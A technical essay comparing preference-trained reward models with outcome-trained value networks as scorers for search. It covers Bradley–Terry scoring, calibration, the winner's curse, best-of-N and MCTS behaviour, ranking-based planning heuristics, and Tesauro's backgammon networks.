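# Preference-trained reward models and outcome-trained value networks as targets for search

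## Two kinds of learned score and what search does with them

Many AI systems decide by search. They generate several options, rate each with a trained neural network, and act on the highest-rated one. A Go program rates the positions its possible moves lead to. A chatbot can write sixteen answers to a question and show the user only the top-rated one. The rating network, or *scorer*, stands in for a *true objective* that the system cannot check while choosing, such as winning the game or giving a correct answer.

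Most scorers are either value networks or reward models. A *value network* predicts the eventual outcome of a game from a position, and it learns from positions in finished games, each labeled with who won. A *reward model* scores an answer or an action, and it usually learns from comparisons in which a person chose the better of two items.

More search has had different results with the two kinds of score. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) report that a version of Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo that searched with many machines won 77% of its games against the single-machine version. With reward models, more search can make results worse. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, cite simulations in which optimizing a learned score far enough made the true reward fall. One proposed reason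 is that value networks are trained to predict the chance of winning, which has a fixed meaning, while reward models are fitted to preferences and produce scores without one. That difference is real, but it is not obvious that it explains the different results.

The options come from a *policy*, a rule (usually another neural network) that gives each possible move or answer a probability. Samples from the policy are the search's *proposals*. The simplest search, *best-of-N*, draws N answers, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Tree search examines a move, the replies to it and the replies to those. In *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), each pass goes down the tree towards moves that have scored well so far, or moves that the policy gives a high probability but the search has seldom tried. The scorer rates the position at the end of the pass, and the program uses that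 rating to update a running average for every move along the way. After many passes, the program plays the move it visited most.

### What training on outcomes recovers

Suppose a position occurs many times in the training games and the player to move goes on to win a fraction p of them. Write 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the network predicts q, its average squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

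The last term does not depend on q, so the error is smallest at q = p. Cross-entropy, the other common loss function, equals −log q for a win and −log(1 − q) for a loss. The slope of its average is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is also zero at q = p. With either function, the best prediction is the probability of winning given the position. In real games, positions past the opening hardly ever repeat, so the network has to estimate p from similar positions, and its errors arise from this estimation.

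Draws slightly change what the value means. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) coded a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1 for AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. The best prediction is then the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, so a value of zero can mean a certain draw or equal chances of winning and losing.

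The probability also depends on who is playing. The AlphaGo paper distinguishes a position's value under perfect play from its value when a particular policy plays both sides, and its network estimated the second to approximate the first. For example, a perfect player might always win an endgame through a narrow sequence of moves that the players in the training games find six times out of ten. A perfectly trained network would rate this position at 60%, which is accurate for those games but too low for a stronger player. Programs that learn by *self-play*, training on games they play against themselves, narrow this gap as they improve, because the newer games come from stronger players.

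### What training on preferences recovers

A reward model never sees a result. Its data are triples: a prompt x, the answer the annotator preferred and the answer the annotator rejected. To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, which makes the chance of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

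The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average of −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer), which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is *pairwise* training, whereas value networks use *pointwise* training, which fits each item's score to its own target number.

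Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the Bradley–Terry formula from one set of assumptions about annotators. Each answer has a fixed utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each answer's utility and picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, this gives the Bradley–Terry formula; if it follows a normal distribution, this gives the closely related Thurstone model. The "utility" in this derivation is whatever influences the average annotator's choice. A bias that the annotators share does not cancel out as noise would, so it becomes part of the fitted score.

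The formula leaves the level of the scores open. Add any number C(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x, and the difference becomes

(r(x, A) + C(x)) − (r(x, B) + C(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The constant C(x) cancels out and leaves the loss unchanged, so no amount of preference data of this kind can determine it. Two answers to one prompt might score 2 and 1, and two answers to another prompt 12 and 11. Both pairs imply a 73% preference for the higher-scoring answer, but the scores don't show whether the second pair is better than the first. Eisenstein and colleagues had this problem when combining several reward models, because the median or minimum of the scores is meaningless if each model has its own C(x). They added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero, which models with pointwise training didn't need.

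Even score differences are hard to compare across prompts. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, notes that some questions are much harder to judge than others, but the standard loss treats annotator noise as equal for all of them. A large gap in quality on a question that people judge erratically can produce the same 73% preference rate as a small gap on an easy one. Sun compares this to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker.

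If every annotator prefers A to B, the loss for that pair is log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score difference. The loss keeps falling as d grows, so no finite d minimizes it. In practice, early stopping, penalties on large scores and the need to fit other pairs with the same network all limit d, so its final size depends on how the model was trained as well as on the answers. The problem is milder for near-certain preferences, but a small error in the estimated preference rate still becomes a large error in the score. Moving from a 50% to a 50.5% preference changes the fitted difference by 0.02, while moving from 99% to 99.5% changes it by 0.7. A value network's scale isn't stretched at the ends in this way, since a position that everyone wins gets a rating of 1, the maximum.

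Reward models also have little data on each answer. An answer typically appears in a single comparison, so the network has to generalize from other answers to score it. Public chatbot rankings instead fit the Bradley–Terry model to whole systems, and Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 systems and more than 1.7 million comparisons. They prove that with enough comparisons, and a true reward that varies smoothly, a reward model's fitted score converges to the true one, up to an additive constant.

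### What calibration means for each

A predictor is *calibrated* when the frequencies it predicts match the actual ones. We can test this directly for a value network by checking whether the player to move wins 70% of the positions it rates at 70%.

A single reward-model score cannot be checked for calibration because it does not predict how often anything happens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that the score is not the probability that an answer is correct, and that an application that needs this probability has to fit an extra layer to convert scores into it. Score differences can be checked because they predict preferences. One can collect all the pairs whose score difference implies a 70% preference and see whether annotators pick the favourite 70% of the time. Choosing one fixed reference answer for each prompt also removes the free constant, so every other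 answer has a definite predicted chance of beating the reference. A reward model can therefore be perfectly calibrated about preferences. The common claim that reward models, unlike value networks, are uncalibrated often rests on a test that applies to value networks but not to reward models.

Neither loss guarantees calibrated predictions. The derivations above describe the best possible prediction with unlimited data, but in practice neural classifiers are often overconfident. Calibration is also a weak property for search to rely on. In a game where each side wins half the time, a network that predicts 50% for every position is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help choose a move. Best-of-N compares answers to one prompt, so only the order of their scores matters.

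### The winner's curse

Search adds its own distortion, whatever the labels were. Suppose several options are equally good and the scorer rates each with some error, too high as often as too low. The option with the top score is then probably one that was rated too high, so its score will be too high on average even though no score was biased before selection. Auction theorists and statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed it for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which is also their name for it.

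The size of the overestimate is easy to calculate when the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) lists the average gap between the highest and lowest of N standard normal draws: 1.128 for N = 2, 3.078 for N = 10 and 5.015 for N = 100. Because the distribution is symmetric, the average maximum is half of each figure. The top score is therefore too high on average by about 0.56s with two candidates, 1.54s with ten and 2.51s with a hundred, so going from ten candidates to a hundred adds less than one s.

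If a value network has errors of 5 percentage points, the highest-scoring of ten equally good moves in an even position will score about 58%, and the highest of a hundred about 63%. If a reward model has errors of half a unit, the highest-scoring of a hundred equally good answers will score about 1.25 units too high. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that implies a 78% preference over a typical answer, when the true figure is 50%. An error shared by all the candidates, such as the free constant C(x), doesn't contribute to this effect, because it shifts every score equally and so doesn't change which candidate is chosen.

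The winner's score overstates its true value most when the candidates are equally good. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, consider three options whose estimates have errors of spread 1. The chosen option's true value falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average when the true values are equal, by 0.54 when they lie one unit apart and by 0.07 when they lie three units apart. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a formula that covers the cases in between. If the candidates' true values have spread t and the errors have spread s, on average a fraction t²/(t² + s²) of the winner's lead over the other candidates is real and the rest comes from error.

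This formula shows how a scorer can look calibrated and still mislead a search. If winning chances have a spread of 20 points across a large database of positions and the network's errors have a spread of 5, about 94% of the variation in its ratings reflects real differences, and a calibration check on the database will look good. But when a search uses the same network to compare the sensible moves in one position, whose true values have a spread of only 2 points, that share falls to 14%.

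Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version with the best test score. With 16 test questions, the top-scoring of four rewrites had a real lead over the average rewrite that was between 1% and 51% of its lead on the test. They scored the rewrites by counting correct answers, without a learned scorer, so the noise in a small test is enough to cause the curse.

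In this simple model, the top-scoring option is still, on average, at least as good as a random one, and a larger N never makes the choice worse. The winner's curse explains why the top score overestimates the option's true value, but it does not by itself explain *overoptimization*, in which stronger search raises the score while the true objective falls.

That requires large errors on particular bad options. Suppose one answer in a hundred has a defect that the scorer rewards so heavily that a defective answer always beats a sound one. Best-of-10 then returns a defective answer 10% of the time, and best-of-100 does so 63% of the time. The flaw would hardly lower the scorer's *held-out accuracy*, the share of unseen labelled pairs that it puts in the right order, since only about 2% of random pairs contain a defective answer.

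Eisenstein and colleagues found real scorers that perform about equally well on such a test but diverge under search. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. On summarization, the mid-sized models averaged 69.3% held-out accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Yet the top-scoring answer out of 16 differed more than half the time between two models from different pretraining runs. The winning answer also scored much lower under models from other pretraining runs than under the model used to select it. Much of what the search found was therefore specific to one scorer. The gap persisted in the larger models they tried.

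### Four differences that usually come together

This arithmetic is the same whether the labels were wins or preferences. The type of label may affect where the large errors lie and whether anything removes them. Comparing AlphaZero with a typical chatbot reward model cannot show whether it does, because the two differ in at least four ways.

The most visible difference is the source of the labels. A value network learns from wins and losses determined by the rules of the game, while a reward model learns from a person's judgment of which answer reads better. The loss function is a separate difference, though people often conflate the two. Chess ratings come from a pairwise model fitted to game results, and one of Eisenstein and colleagues' scorers, for factual consistency, was trained pointwise on labels for single examples.

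New labels on what the search finds can correct errors in a learned score. AlphaZero's search picks the moves in its training games, so when the network overrates some kind of position, the program plays into it, loses, and trains on the loss. A reward model with a fixed set of comparisons gets no such correction. In the example of the defective answers, a few hundred fresh labels on the winners of best-of-100 would expose the flaw, which barely shows up in random pairs.

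The last difference is how the search uses the score. Best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest score, while MCTS averages the scores of many positions that follow each move before choosing one.

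## Which properties of a score each search method uses

Some search methods use only the order of scores, meaning which of two options scores higher. Others also use the size of the differences between scores, and some decisions depend on the absolute level, such as whether 0.7 means a 70% chance of winning. Reward models and value networks differ most clearly in their units and levels. If a search method uses only the order, its failures can't be caused by the score lacking a fixed unit or zero point.

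| Decision | What it uses | Changes to the score that leave it unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N on one prompt | Order | Any increasing function |
| Minimax, which assumes best play by both sides | Order | Any increasing function |
| Averaging over dice rolls or other chance events | Relative size of differences | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant |
| MCTS with a fixed exploration constant | Actual size of differences | Adding a constant |
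| Stopping at a target, such as a 95% chance of success | Level | None |

### Best-of-N

An exact formula shows that best-of-N uses only the order. Take one prompt and give each answer a quantile u, the share of the policy's answers to that prompt that score lower. Let Q(u) be the average true value of the answers at quantile u, for example the fraction of them that are correct. The policy draws N answers independently, and we assume no ties. An answer at quantile u outscores each of the other N − 1 answers with probability u, so it outscores all of them with probability u^(N−1). A random answer is equally likely to fall at any quantile, and any of the N answers can be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density N·u^(N−1). The winner's average true value is therefore

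V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove this identity and build a theory of best-of-N on it. Best-of-N depends on the scores only through the quantiles, which a strictly increasing function doesn't change. A developer can double the scores, squash them into the range from 0 to 1 or convert them into probabilities after training, and best-of-N will still return the same answer. The function can differ from prompt to prompt, so the free constant in Bradley–Terry scores doesn't affect best-of-N.

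A function applied to the scores must be strictly increasing to preserve their order. Clipping the scores at a ceiling creates ties, which the search has to break at random. An adjustment that depends on something besides the score, such as a deduction for long answers, can change the order and therefore the choice.

The formula also shows which part of the order matters. With N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of answers almost half the time. Gui and colleagues derive the value of one more sample:

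V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u).

A new answer changes the result only if it outscores the current best. The factor u^N(1 − u) is the probability that the current best lies below quantile u and the new answer lies above it. If Q never falls as u rises, this integral cannot be negative, so best-of-N can get worse with more samples only if some higher-scoring answers are worse on average than lower-scoring ones.

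In the example of the defective answers, suppose the fraction of correct answers rises in step with the score, so that Q(u) = u, except in the top 1%, where every answer is defective and wrong. Then V(N) = N/(N+1) · 0.99^(N+1). A single answer is correct 49% of the time, best-of-10 is correct 81% of the time, and best-of-100 only 36%. Applying an increasing function to the score doesn't change these figures, because the answers stay in the same order. A more flexible correction could help by changing the order. With enough labelled answers from the top 1%, a developer could learn that the highest scores go with wrong answers and move those answers to the bottom.

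### Minimax and averaging

In games without dice or hidden cards, the classic search method is *minimax*. The program scores the positions at the ends of the tree (the leaves) and works back to the root, taking the highest score among the continuations on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. Applying an increasing function to every leaf score doesn't change the move it chooses, because both steps depend only on the order of the scores, which the function preserves.

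Averages depend on more than the order of the values. In the lecture slides *Games*, Danyluk (2017) compares two moves in a game with chance events. The first leads to a leaf worth 2 with probability 0.9 and a leaf worth 3 with probability 0.1. The second leads to leaves worth 1 and 4 with the same probabilities. The averages are 2.1 and 1.3, so the first move is better. If we replace the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 with 1, 20, 30 and 400, their order is the same, but the averages become 21 and 40.9, so the second move is better. Only multiplying all the values by a positive number and adding a constant to them are sure to preserve choices based on averages.

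This matters for reward models because a difference between two Bradley–Terry scores is the log-odds of a preference, which for a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose a game tree has two branches with two leaves each. Both of branch A's leaves have a 0.6 chance of winning, while branch B's leaves have chances of 0.99 and 0.15.

| Rule | Branch A | Branch B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.60 | 0.57 | A |
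| Mean log-odds | 0.41 | 1.43 | B |
| Maximum probability | 0.60 | 0.99 | B |
| Maximum log-odds | 0.41 | 4.60 | B |

If a coin toss decides which leaf the game reaches, a branch's chance of winning is the average of its two leaf probabilities, so A is better. Averaging log-odds instead gives too much weight to B's good leaf, because log-odds stretch the scale near certainty. Raising that leaf from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than half a percentage point to B's chance of winning, but it raises B's mean log-odds from 1.43 to 2.59. If the player can choose the leaf, B is better, and taking the maximum selects B on either scale.

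MCTS averages scores even in games without chance, but the average changes as the search goes on. Suppose the player chooses the leaf in branch B. Early on, the search may visit both leaves equally often, giving B an average probability of 0.57. Later it visits the better leaf more often, and B's average passes A's 0.60 once that leaf has about 54% of the visits. The choice of scale therefore matters most in short searches.

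*Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2021) describes how averaging scores affects play in platform games, where a character has to jump over deadly gaps. A few fatal attempts lower the average for jumping, so a short search often prefers to stand still. If standing still scores 0.5, a successful jump 0.6 and death 0, and 80% of jumps succeed, then jumping averages 0.48 and the character stands still. If a successful jump scores 0.7 instead, jumping averages 0.56 and the character jumps, even though the order of the outcomes is the same.

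Their alternative uses only the order of outcomes. It rates each action by the estimated probability that a random outcome of that action beats a random outcome of another. Jumping beats standing still 80% of the time, whatever numbers the outcomes have. But this rule cannot account for how bad an outcome is. Joppen and Fürnkranz point out that it would prefer a medical treatment that cured 51% of patients and killed 49% to no treatment. They therefore add a version in which the designer can mark some outcomes as much worse than others, which restores a rough measure of distance.

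Tree search can work without a score for each outcome. Joppen, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2018), in *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search*, built a version of MCTS that uses only comparisons between pairs of simulated continuations. On the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, it won about as often as ordinary MCTS when each method had its best settings. Both methods used the same hand-written heuristic, but the new one used only which of two heuristic values was better. It also needs more computation because it follows two actions at every position, so a path of ten positions becomes a tree of 1,023.

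### Averaging scores when choosing a policy

Averaging log-odds can also affect which policy a developer trains. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the Bradley–Terry model describes preferences perfectly and the scores are exact. Answers X, Y and Z score 0, ln 9 ≈ 2.20 and ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Annotators prefer Y to X 90% of the time, Z to X 67% of the time and Y to Z 82% of the time. A policy free to choose any answer should always give Y, whether it is judged by its average score or by how often annotators prefer its answers.

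Now suppose the policy has to give X exactly twice as often as Y. The highest average score comes from giving X two thirds of the time and Y one third, which averages 0.73, while always giving Z averages 0.69. Yet Z wins more comparisons against this mixture than it loses:

(2/3)·(2/3) + (1/3)·(2/11) = 50/99 ≈ 50.5%.

The margin is small here, but it can be much larger. If X, Y and Z score 0, 10 and 3, the mixture still has a higher average than Z, 3.33 to 3, but Z wins 64% of comparisons against it. Y's high score raises the mixture's average a lot, but Y can do no more than win every comparison it appears in.

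Munos and colleagues note that a softer form of this constraint can arise when training penalizes a policy for moving away from a reference policy, as is common with language models. A developer who wants answers that people prefer as often as possible should then maximize the probability of winning instead of the average score. Best-of-N doesn't have this problem on a single prompt because it doesn't average, so it returns Y whenever Y is among the candidates.

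### Exploration constants

MCTS also depends on the size of score differences when it decides where to search next. A standard rule, called UCT, adds a bonus for seldom-tried moves and picks the move a with the highest value of

average score of a + λ·√(ln n / n_a),

where n is the number of visits to the position, n_a is the number of times the search has tried move a, and λ is the *exploration constant*. Suppose λ = 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. One move averages 0.60 over 80 visits, for a total of 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84. Another averages 0.45 over 20 visits, for a total of 0.45 + 0.48 = 0.93, so the search tries it next. If we multiply all the scores by ten, the totals become 6.24 and 4.98, and the search stays with the first move. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so UCT needs a known unit but not a known zero point.

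The rule's mathematical guarantee assumes that rewards lie between 0 and a known maximum c, which sets the size of the exploration term. *Extreme Value Monte Carlo Tree Search for Classical Planning* (2024) notes that practitioners often tune c without regard to the maximum reward. Choosing the exploration constant λ is equivalent to choosing a scale for the scores, because a search with constant λ picks the same moves as one that divides the scores by λ and uses a constant of 1 (*Investigating Scale Independent UCT Exploration Factor Strategies*, 2025).

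Value networks for win-or-lose games have a known range, unlike reward models and many of the scores used in planning, where a program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Wissow and Asai (2023) add in *Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning* that the range of planning scores often differs between branches of the same tree, so no single exploration constant fits all of them. They replaced the constant with the measured standard deviation of each branch's scores. Their planner outperformed a standard greedy search and versions of MCTS with other exploration rules.

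Another solution is to measure the range during the search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that also plays Atari video games, rescales values to run from 0 to 1 using the lowest and highest values seen so far in the tree. This can magnify meaningless differences. In an example from *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), all the values in a tree lie between 0 and 0.0001, so rescaling turns 0.00001 and 0.00005 into 0.1 and 0.5. The paper's remedy is to treat the range as at least 0.01.

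These methods could also give a reward model's scores a unit if they lack one, but they wouldn't turn log-odds into probabilities. In the two-branch example, rescaling the log-odds to run from 0 to 1 still leaves B with the higher average.

### Decisions that need the level

A score needs a fixed meaning if a developer wants to stop drawing answers once one has a 95% chance of being correct, pass a question to a person if none does, or divide a limited number of samples among many questions. For example, more samples can raise the chance of a correct answer by at most 3 percentage points when the best answer so far is 97% likely to be correct, but by up to 60 points when it is 40% likely. Bradley–Terry scores can't be used for these decisions because the scores for each prompt can be shifted by an arbitrary constant. The same problem arises within a tree if the scorer has learned only to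 compare continuations of the same partial solution, because the constant can then differ between branches.

A calibrated value network provides the absolute level of a score directly, while a reward model needs an extra layer that converts its scores and accounts for differences between prompts. If this conversion is increasing for each prompt, it improves decisions about when to stop and how to allocate compute, without changing which candidate best-of-N picks from a fixed set.

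Choosing N requires information about true values, which the ranks don't contain. Gui and colleagues get this information from answers already labelled correct or incorrect. They use part of the data to estimate whether the highest-scoring answers are worse than average, choose a limit on N if they are, and check the limit on the rest. They also prove that changing Q only in the top share δ of answers moves V(N) by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the range of true values. For a defect in the top 0.1%, that bound is 1% of the range at N = 10 and 63% at N = 1,000. A test with small N can therefore miss a flaw that ruins a larger search, and no finite set of answers can show that the curve keeps rising once N exceeds the size of the set.

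### Planning heuristics that learn to rank

If a search uses only the order of the scores, training a scorer to predict exact values may be unnecessary. Research on *classical planning*, which deals with known worlds without chance or opponents, supports this. A planning *heuristic* is a score h(s) that usually estimates the remaining cost of reaching the goal from state s. A *forward search* keeps a list of states it has reached but not explored, and repeatedly explores the one with the lowest value. Greedy best-first search uses h alone as this value, while A* uses g + h, where g is the cost of reaching the state from the start.

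Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023), in *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*, argue for training the heuristic h to rank states, whereas most researchers train it pointwise to match the true remaining cost. They prove that a forward search explores only states on one optimal path if and only if the next state on that path always has the lowest value on the open list. Matching the true cost is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Even with perfect cost estimates, A* can waste time when many solutions have the same cost, and greedy search can return a suboptimal plan.

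They trained h with the loss log(1 + e^d), where d is the value of a state on the optimal path minus the value of a competing state off the path. This is the same formula as the Bradley–Terry loss, but the labels come from solved problems instead of people's choices. In A* tests on eight types of problem, the ranking heuristic solved 91% of elevator-scheduling problems, compared with 36% for the cost-trained heuristic. On the hardest Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes boxes to target squares, it solved 55%, compared with 42%. Greedy search showed smaller gains and several ties, and on one type of problem the heuristic trained for A* solved 98% while the cost-trained heuristic solved 100%, so the paper's statement that ranking is "*always* better" is too strong.

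Part of the gain also came from the training data. The main ranking losses used states next to the optimal path, while the cost loss used only states on it. A simpler ranking loss compared only states on the path. With A*, it beat the cost loss on 14 of 16 test sets, tied on one and lost on one, so ranking helped even without the extra states. It solved 75% of the elevator problems, which suggests that the extra states contributed to the 91%.

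*Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* (2024) illustrates why states off the path matter with a heuristic that predicts the cost perfectly for every state on a training plan but gives misleading values to neighbouring states. In the same example, a heuristic that ranks the plan's states ahead of their neighbours leads greedy search straight to the goal. Garrett, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2016), in *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics*, found that on planning-competition problems, heuristics trained to rank outperformed those trained by ordinary regression.

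The ranking loss has to match the search algorithm that will use the heuristic. When Chrestien and colleagues ran A* on their largest mazes, it solved 37% with a heuristic trained for greedy search and 49% with one trained for A*. A* adds the heuristic value h to the cost of the path so far, so doubling h can change which state A* expands first, even though the order of states by h alone stays the same. Ranking heuristics also don't estimate how far away the goal is or show when the search has reached it.

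These results suggest that pairwise training does not in itself handicap a search that uses the order of the scores. But they assume that the labels reflect a consistent order, which human preferences may lack. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three equally large groups of people disagree, so that two thirds of all people prefer Y to X, two thirds prefer Z to Y, and two thirds prefer X to Z. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores match each answer's average win rate against the answers in the training data. If half of those answers are X and the rest are split evenly between Y and Z, Y gets the highest score. If half are Y and the rest are split evenly between X and Z, Z does. The answer that best-of-N returns can therefore depend on which answers the annotators compared, even with unlimited data.

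A missing scale can explain why a search goes wrong when it averages reward-model scores, uses an unsuitable exploration constant or compares scores across prompts. It cannot by itself explain why best-of-N gets worse with more samples. That happens only when bad answers outrank better ones, and adding a scale does not change the ranking. The choice between pairwise and pointwise training may still affect best-of-N, but only by changing which answers the network ranks highest.

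## Backgammon: expert comparisons against game outcomes

Backgammon provides an early test of how the labels and the loss affect a scorer when the search stays simple. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro trained neural networks for the game, first on an expert's scores for individual moves, then on the expert's choices between moves, and finally on the results of games.

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their pieces in opposite directions around a board. A player can hit a piece that stands alone, which sends it back to the start, or line up pieces to block the opponent's path. The first player to remove all their pieces wins. A player typically has about 20 legal moves for a roll, and the opponent then has 21 possible rolls with about 20 replies to each, so deep search was impractical. Tesauro's early programs scored every legal move and played the one with the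 highest score. This is best-of-N with all the legal moves as candidates, so only the order of the scores affects which move is played.

### Scores from an expert

Tesauro and Sejnowski started with pointwise training in *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*. Tesauro, a strong player, rated moves in 3,202 positions on a scale from −100 to +100. *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (Tesauro and Sejnowski, 1989) explains that he rated the moves rather than the resulting positions because people find it very hard to put a number on the overall value of a position.

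The expert could rate only a few moves in each position, and experts rarely comment on bad moves. But the program had to score every legal move, and a network trained only on good moves tends to give everything a high score. Tesauro and Sejnowski therefore gave some of the unrated moves random targets between −65 and +35, assuming these moves were probably bad. The best network won about 59% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems. Without these random targets in training, the win rate was 45%.

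### Comparison training

In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (1988), Tesauro trained networks on move choices instead of scores. He recorded 400 games in which he played both sides, and trained the networks to rate each move he chose above every other legal move. This method didn't require the expert to invent scores, and it gave every bad move a label.

The network has two halves with the same weights. Each half converts one position into a number f, and the output unit receives the difference between the two numbers. The target is 1 if position a is better and 0 if position b is. With the logistic output unit that was standard in such networks, the output is

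P(a better than b) = σ(f(a) − f(b)),

which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Swapping the positions turns a prediction of 70% into 30%, and the network can't prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, because each position has a single number. After training, one half is enough to score moves.

This is very close to a modern reward model, except that a single expert chose among about 20 moves, whereas annotators usually choose between two answers. Researchers at the time also usually trained networks to minimize squared error instead of the Bradley–Terry log loss, but both losses are smallest when the prediction equals the actual preference rate.

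Tesauro compared the method with pointwise training on the same recorded choices. In the largest category of test positions, the comparison network picked the expert's move 65% of the time, against 58% for the pointwise network. Wins against Gammontool rose from 59% to 64%. The older networks made an atrocious blunder in about every other game, often for no reason Tesauro could find. The new networks blundered less often, and their mistakes were easier to understand.

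The evidence for these gains is fairly limited. Each category had 200 test positions, so a gain of seven percentage points is 14 positions. The 59% figure comes from 500 games, so its margin of error is about four percentage points either way.

The network's inputs and size changed along with the loss. The pointwise network for this category had 651 inputs describing the board before and after a move, 12 hidden units and about 8,000 weights. The comparison network had 289 inputs describing only the board after the move, no hidden units and about 300 weights. The new method also dropped the random targets, and Tesauro thought that dropping them might account for some of the improvement in the blunders. His earlier paper with Sejnowski had described the old networks' mistakes as falling into clear categories, not as random.

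Tesauro regarded each half of the network as an absolute evaluation of a position, but comparisons don't determine the level of the scores. All the legal ways to play a roll usually move a player's pieces the same total distance, so the player's lead in the race is the same whichever move they choose, unless a move hits an opposing piece. The expert's choices therefore contain almost no direct information about how much that lead is worth, although the lead strongly affects the chance of winning. A network could greatly overvalue or undervalue the lead and still match nearly all of the expert's choices.

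### Learning from who won

The third method used no expert labels. Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, trained a value network through self-play with an algorithm called TD(λ). Let P_t be the network's estimate, after t moves, of White's chance of winning. After each move the algorithm changes the weights by

α · (P_{t+1} − P_t) · Σ_{k=1}^{t} λ^(t−k) ∇P_k,

where α is a small learning rate and ∇P_k is the change in weights that raises the estimate for position k fastest. If the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.60 after a move, the update raises the estimate for the earlier position too. With λ = 0.7, the setting Tesauro used, the position before that gets 0.7 times as strong a push and the one before that 0.49 times. At the end of the game, the actual result z, which is 1 if White won and 0 if Black did, takes the place of the next estimate.

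When λ = 1, the pushes on position k over the rest of the game add up to

(P_{k+1} − P_k) + (P_{k+2} − P_{k+1}) + … + (z − P_last) = z − P_k.

This is the same as pointwise training on the final result with squared error, apart from small changes in the weights during the game. With a smaller λ, later estimates partly replace the result. These estimates vary less than a single game's result, which depends on the dice, but they can be wrong, especially early in training.

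The network chose the moves for both sides, picking the move with the highest estimate when playing White and the lowest when playing Black. It started with random weights, and at that point it won about 1% of games against Gammontool. The program, which Tesauro later called TD-Gammon, also learned to predict *gammons*, wins that count double because the loser hasn't removed any pieces.

The main rival was Neurogammon, Tesauro's previous program, which won all five of its matches at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989) says the program was trained by backpropagation on expert data, both for choosing moves and for doubling the stakes. The move data came from recorded games, and the expert's move was treated as the best in each position. The network's inputs included the raw board and hand-designed features, such as the strength of a blockade.

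For a closer match, Tesauro also applied comparison training to more than 15,000 expert positions, using networks with the same raw inputs as the self-play networks. Tesauro, in the conference version of *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, adds a self-play network that had Neurogammon's features. The best results against Gammontool were:

| Inputs | Trained on expert choices | Trained on game results |
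|---|---|---|
| Raw board only | 59.4% | 66.2% |
| With hand-designed features | 65% (Neurogammon) | 73% |

In both rows, training on game results produced the stronger player. With raw inputs, the self-play network beat the comparison-trained one in 55% of 10,000 games. After 200,000 training games, it also tied with Neurogammon without any of the features. The version with features, trained on more than 300,000 games, beat Neurogammon nearly 60% of the time.

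On 500 test positions with the two sides' pieces in contact, the comparison-trained networks matched the expert's move more often than the self-play networks did. They therefore ranked higher on held-out preference accuracy, even though the self-play networks won more games. Tesauro points out that the same person supplied the training choices and the test answers, so a network could score well by copying that person's habits, including the bad ones.

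Expert choices were sometimes better training labels than game results. In the simplest endgames, where both players are only removing pieces, Tesauro could calculate the best move exactly and test both kinds of network against it. Networks trained on about 1,700 expert choices did better than small self-play networks, which caught up only when he gave them more hidden units. Removing as many pieces as possible is almost always right in these positions, so the expert probably made few mistakes.

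### Human opponents and deeper search

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that TD-Gammon improved against leading human players with each version. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games in 1991, about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992, and version 2.1 lost 1 point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. These are small samples for a dice game, but Robertie's analysis also put version 2.1 within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans.

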